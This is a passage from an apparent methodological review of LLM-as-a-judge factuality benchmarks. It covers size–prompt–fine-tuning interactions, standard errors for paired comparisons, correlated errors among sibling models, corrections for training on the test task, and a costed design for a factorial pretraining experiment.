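The interaction between model size and prompt is zero in the overall scores, so the larger model's lead is the same with either prompt. But the interaction varies between parts of the benchmark. On the LLM-AggreFact claims, adding examples to the prompt raised the smaller model's score by 12.4 points and the larger model's by 9.1, an interaction of −3.3. On Hover's multi-document claims, the gains were 2.9 and 5.2 points, an interaction of +2.3.

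Size and fine-tuning interacted much more strongly in Kumar and colleagues' test of financial text, where models had to name the type of an inconsistency:

| | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33.0% | 61.5% | +28.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.7% | 62.9% | +14.2 |
| Gain from the larger model | +15.7 | +1.4 | −14.3 |

The larger model leads by about 8.6 points on average across prompting and fine-tuning, but a developer should expect a much larger lead with prompting alone and almost none after fine-tuning.

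An interaction between model and prompt can even change which model is better. On the LLM-AggreFact claims, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.1 and GPT-4o scored 85.0 without examples in the prompt, but with examples Claude scored 86.2 and GPT-4o scored 89.5. GPT-4o helped choose which labels to recheck, but this should favour it mainly without examples, so it does not explain the reversal.

Size may also interact with pretraining data. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes the memorising of leaked test questions to a model's number of parameters and to how much memorising the questions lowers its training loss. If a corpus contains a benchmark, a larger model may gain more from the leak, and that gain would look like better judging in a comparison of model sizes. Which corpus works better can also depend on model size. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 corpora by the accuracy of models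 with 150 million parameters, about 80% of the pairwise rankings held at 1 billion. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of the other 20%.

The size of an interaction depends on how improvement is measured. The examples added 6.7 points to both Llama models' scores. But they closed 31% of the larger model's gap to a perfect score and 20% of the smaller model's, so by that measure they helped the larger model more.

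The measured effect of size also depends on the range of sizes compared. On Qi and colleagues' summary benchmark, size made a large difference up to 7 billion parameters and very little beyond that. Size can therefore look more important than prompts if a study compares very different sizes but very similar prompts.

### How much of a difference could be chance?

CLEARFACTS has 1,590 claims, and another sample of claims would give slightly different scores. If a judge's true accuracy is p and the n claims are independent, the usual formula, which Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is

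Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 82% accuracy, the standard error is 0.96 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.9 points either way. CLEARFACTS reports macro F1, which should have an interval of similar width because the two classes are similar in size.

If two judges saw separate samples of 1,590 claims, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times larger, or 1.36 points. The 2.7-point gain from multi-hop examples would then be right at the edge of what chance could produce. But both judges saw the same claims, so a paired comparison is possible. Let d be the share of claims on which the two verdicts differ, and Δ the difference in accuracy. Then

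Standard error of the paired difference = √((d − Δ²) / n)

o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different verdicts on 14.7% of the claims, so the standard error of their difference is 0.96 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar result across many benchmarks and model pairs. The paired standard error is usually about as large as that of a single score, which gives readers a rough check when a paper publishes only accuracies.

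Two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model probably agree more often. If the versions with and without multi-hop examples differed on 10% of the claims, the standard error would be 0.79 points and the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 1.2 to 4.2 points. Pairing would make a borderline result fairly clear. It would help less in comparing ClearCheck and MiniCheck, because the separate steps of 1.6 and 1.0 points are still within or close to the margin of error. Researchers who divide a gap into smaller parts need more claims to measure each one.

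Judges that change their answers from run to run add more noise. Wang found that this noise usually contributes more to the paired error than the choice of questions does, and that averaging several answers per question can greatly reduce it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging reduced the smallest difference a test could reliably detect from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. The benefit would be smaller for a judge such as Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always repeated its factuality verdicts in the *JudgeSense* tests.

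These formulas assume that the claims are independent, but several claims may concern the same document, and a judge that misreads it can get all of them wrong. Miller treats such claims as a cluster and accounts for the correlation within clusters when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In *JudgeSense*, the 250 factuality statements come from 125 TruthfulQA records, but allowing for this did not change its conclusions.

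Tests on the claims can't show how much a model's score would change if its developer trained it again. Magnusson and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion parameters three times each, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. On most tasks, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some corpora. Scores may vary less between fine-tuning runs, but Seo and colleagues give only one score for each tuned version. If the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, the difference between two versions would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Together with sampling error, this variation would make the multi-hop gain uncertain again.

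Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. In a two-by-two table, the interaction is the difference between the two gains. If the gains vary independently and each has a standard error of s, their average has a standard error of s/√2 and their difference has a standard error of √2 × s, which is twice as large. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average therefore takes four times as many claims. On Hover, with about 280 claims, the interaction of 2.3 points could easily be chance.

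### Why sibling models are not independent evidence

Testing more models from the same company may not solve the problem of relying on one model, because those models share data, training methods and default settings. If an unusual batch of training data makes one Qwen model sensitive to wording, it may do the same to other Qwen models. Treating their results as independent evidence would then count the same cause several times.

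Seven of the 25 judges in *JudgeSense* come from one company. Grouping the judges by company, instead of treating them as independent, made the standard errors for the average effect of rewording the prompt 1.37 to 1.63 times as large. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the judges provided only as much information as about 38% to 53% as many independent judges would.

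This changed some of the conclusions. The loss of agreement on factuality still counted as meaningful, but the results no longer established a meaningful loss for choosing the more relevant passage or for choosing the response people preferred. With independent judges, the results would have established a meaningful loss on all four tasks.

Grouping by company may still count too much evidence, because companies also train on similar material. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their number of effectively independent votes is

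k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, so their votes carried only as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The labels were majority votes of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli measured shared mistakes on individual items, not whether size or a prompt has the same effect in each model family, but both kinds of similarity reduce how much new information an extra model adds.

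In a study of model size, the number of independent observations is closer to the number of model families than to the number of models. Qi and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 judges, which gives a detailed picture of how one family changes with size. In Chen and colleagues' test of filtering false claims, each of three families showed a different trend with size, and testing more Qwen3 sizes would not show which trend is typical.

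### Methods that separate some of the effects

When the training data is unknown, researchers can give every model the same extra training before they compare them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) propose this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their concern is that some developers include material in pretraining that resembles a benchmark's task, such as multiple-choice questions, without including the benchmark itself. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU (multiple-choice questions about many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In simplified form, they fitted

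Accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × New

C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing, and "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is the lead of newer models over older ones at equal computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The lead almost disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems.

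They also reproduced this lead on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and further training of both the copies and the originals removed the gap. Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal computation before the adjustment, but afterwards the three families followed nearly the same trend.

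To use this method on judges, a researcher would fine-tune each candidate on the same documents, claims and labels. Kumar and colleagues did nearly this with their two Qwen models, and the gap between them almost closed. But equal scores after tuning don't prove the models were equally good to begin with, because faulty labels or overlapping categories can limit every model to the same maximum score. The method also requires a large set of suitable examples and access to each model's weights or a fine-tuning service. Finally, it measures how good a judge each model can become with fine-tuning, while many developers need to know how well a model judges with a prompt alone.

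Another approach is to compare existing models instead of training new ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) combined results from about 100 public models. It describes each model by a few general abilities and assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those abilities. Researchers could add factuality judgement to this analysis and look for families that judge better or worse than their general abilities predict.

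It could not easily separate size from the amount of pretraining text. Researchers usually estimate computation as

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on almost nine times as much text takes the same computation as training a 70-billion-parameter one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B, which were trained with similar amounts of computation, were about equally accurate. They suggest that a model family's apparent efficiency may come mainly from training on material that resembles the test.

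Researchers can experiment directly on the corpus using suites of models with public training data. Magnusson and colleagues released 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three random starts. At a fixed size, only the corpus and the random start differ. However, these models are probably too small to judge well. Of the ten tests in the study, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, is the closest to judging a claim against a source. It was also the only test on which the models did not achieve meaningful accuracy.

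Checkpoints from a single pretraining run all have the same number of parameters. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model could typically complete sentences with facts after 70,000 training steps and answer open questions about them after 85,000. It could verify statements of those facts only much later, in the third stage of pretraining, when it learned to handle longer texts. A model may therefore know a fact long before it can judge a claim about it. But the third stage may have changed the kind of text the model was trained on as well as the amount, so the comparison does not show which of these changes improved verification.

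Researchers can separate the effects of prompts and models with far fewer resources by using a factorial design, which tests every combination of the choices. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the 60 resulting judges checked 600 answers to very difficult questions against the correct answers. Because every model received every prompt, differences between the models cannot explain the average difference between prompts. The table shows the average change when only one choice varied.

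| Choice | Change in accuracy | Verdicts changed | Change in leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.2 points | 4.1% | 23.2 points |
| Prompt | 0.4 points | 2.5% | 18.1 points |
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 points | 2.0% | 2.3 points |

Leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest, although accuracy hardly changed. The choice of model had the largest effect in every column, but that choice combines size, pretraining and fine-tuning, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

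The accuracy figures also depend on the judges. When at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed on an answer, that answer became the label. This rule set 553 of the 600 labels, so an error shared by at least 90% of them would count as correct. Differences between models could be larger if the labels were independent of the judges.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff do not report how many verdicts would change if they ran the same judge again. Yorke (2026) measured this in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, using GPT-4.1 to choose between two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Yorke ran all eight combinations of two sets of criteria, two output formats and two task descriptions at least twice each. Switching to criteria that put factual accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes. But repeating the original setup changed 21.2%, and repeating the new one changed 19.3%, so the new criteria account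 for only about 6.7 points.

A factorial design can't separate the effects of factors that change together in its conditions. In the same experiment, asking for a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6% of the outcomes. With the original criteria, that version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors. Yorke therefore describes the result as the combined effect of several instructions.

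### An experiment that would isolate each factor

To separate all four factors, researchers would have to pretrain the models themselves. One possible design uses two model sizes, 2 and 8 billion parameters, and two corpora that differ in one respect, such as their share of encyclopedia text. Every model is trained on 800 billion tokens, so the larger ones do not get more text. Training each combination of size and corpus from three random starts gives 12 base models.

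The researchers then fine-tune each base model in two ways. One version learns only from general instructions. The other learns from the same number of examples, but some are document–claim pairs labeled by humans rather than by a larger teacher model. Each of the 24 judges receives four prompts, which combine a lenient or strict instruction with zero or nine solved examples. These combinations would also separate the effects of the two changes in Seo and colleagues' few-shot prompt. Every judge sees the same claims twice so that the researchers can measure noise.

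| Stage | Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 base models | 200,000 | $500,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 24 judges | 600 | $1,500 |
| Judging | About 305,000 verdicts on 1,590 claims | Roughly 100 | $250 |

The pretraining estimate uses the formula for computation and assumes that one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total computation is about six times that of the 75 largest *DataDecide* models. The fine-tuning estimate is based on ClearCheck, which took about five hours to fine-tune on eight GPUs. The judging estimate assumes short answers without written reasoning. Almost all the money goes on model size and pretraining data, which may be why researchers have studied prompts and fine-tuning in more detail.

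Even this experiment would miss small effects. If accuracy varies by 2 points between random starts, the standard error would be about 1.2 points for the average effect of size and about 2.3 points for the interaction between size and corpus. The researchers could detect a size effect of around 3 points, but only interactions of 5 points or more. They should also train one 8-billion-parameter model first to check that it can do the task, since Luo and colleagues' models of similar size barely beat guessing. All 12 models would still come from a single family, with the same architecture and training method.

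A cheaper experiment could use existing open models from five families, taking one model with about 8 billion parameters and one with about 70 billion from each. Fine-tuning all ten in the same two ways would take roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, if the time grows in proportion to model size. With the same four prompts, the experiment could measure how prompts and fine-tuning data affect accuracy, and test whether the larger model is still more accurate across families. It could not separate the effect of pretraining data from the effects of other differences between families, and it would depend on developers reporting how much text each model was pretrained on.
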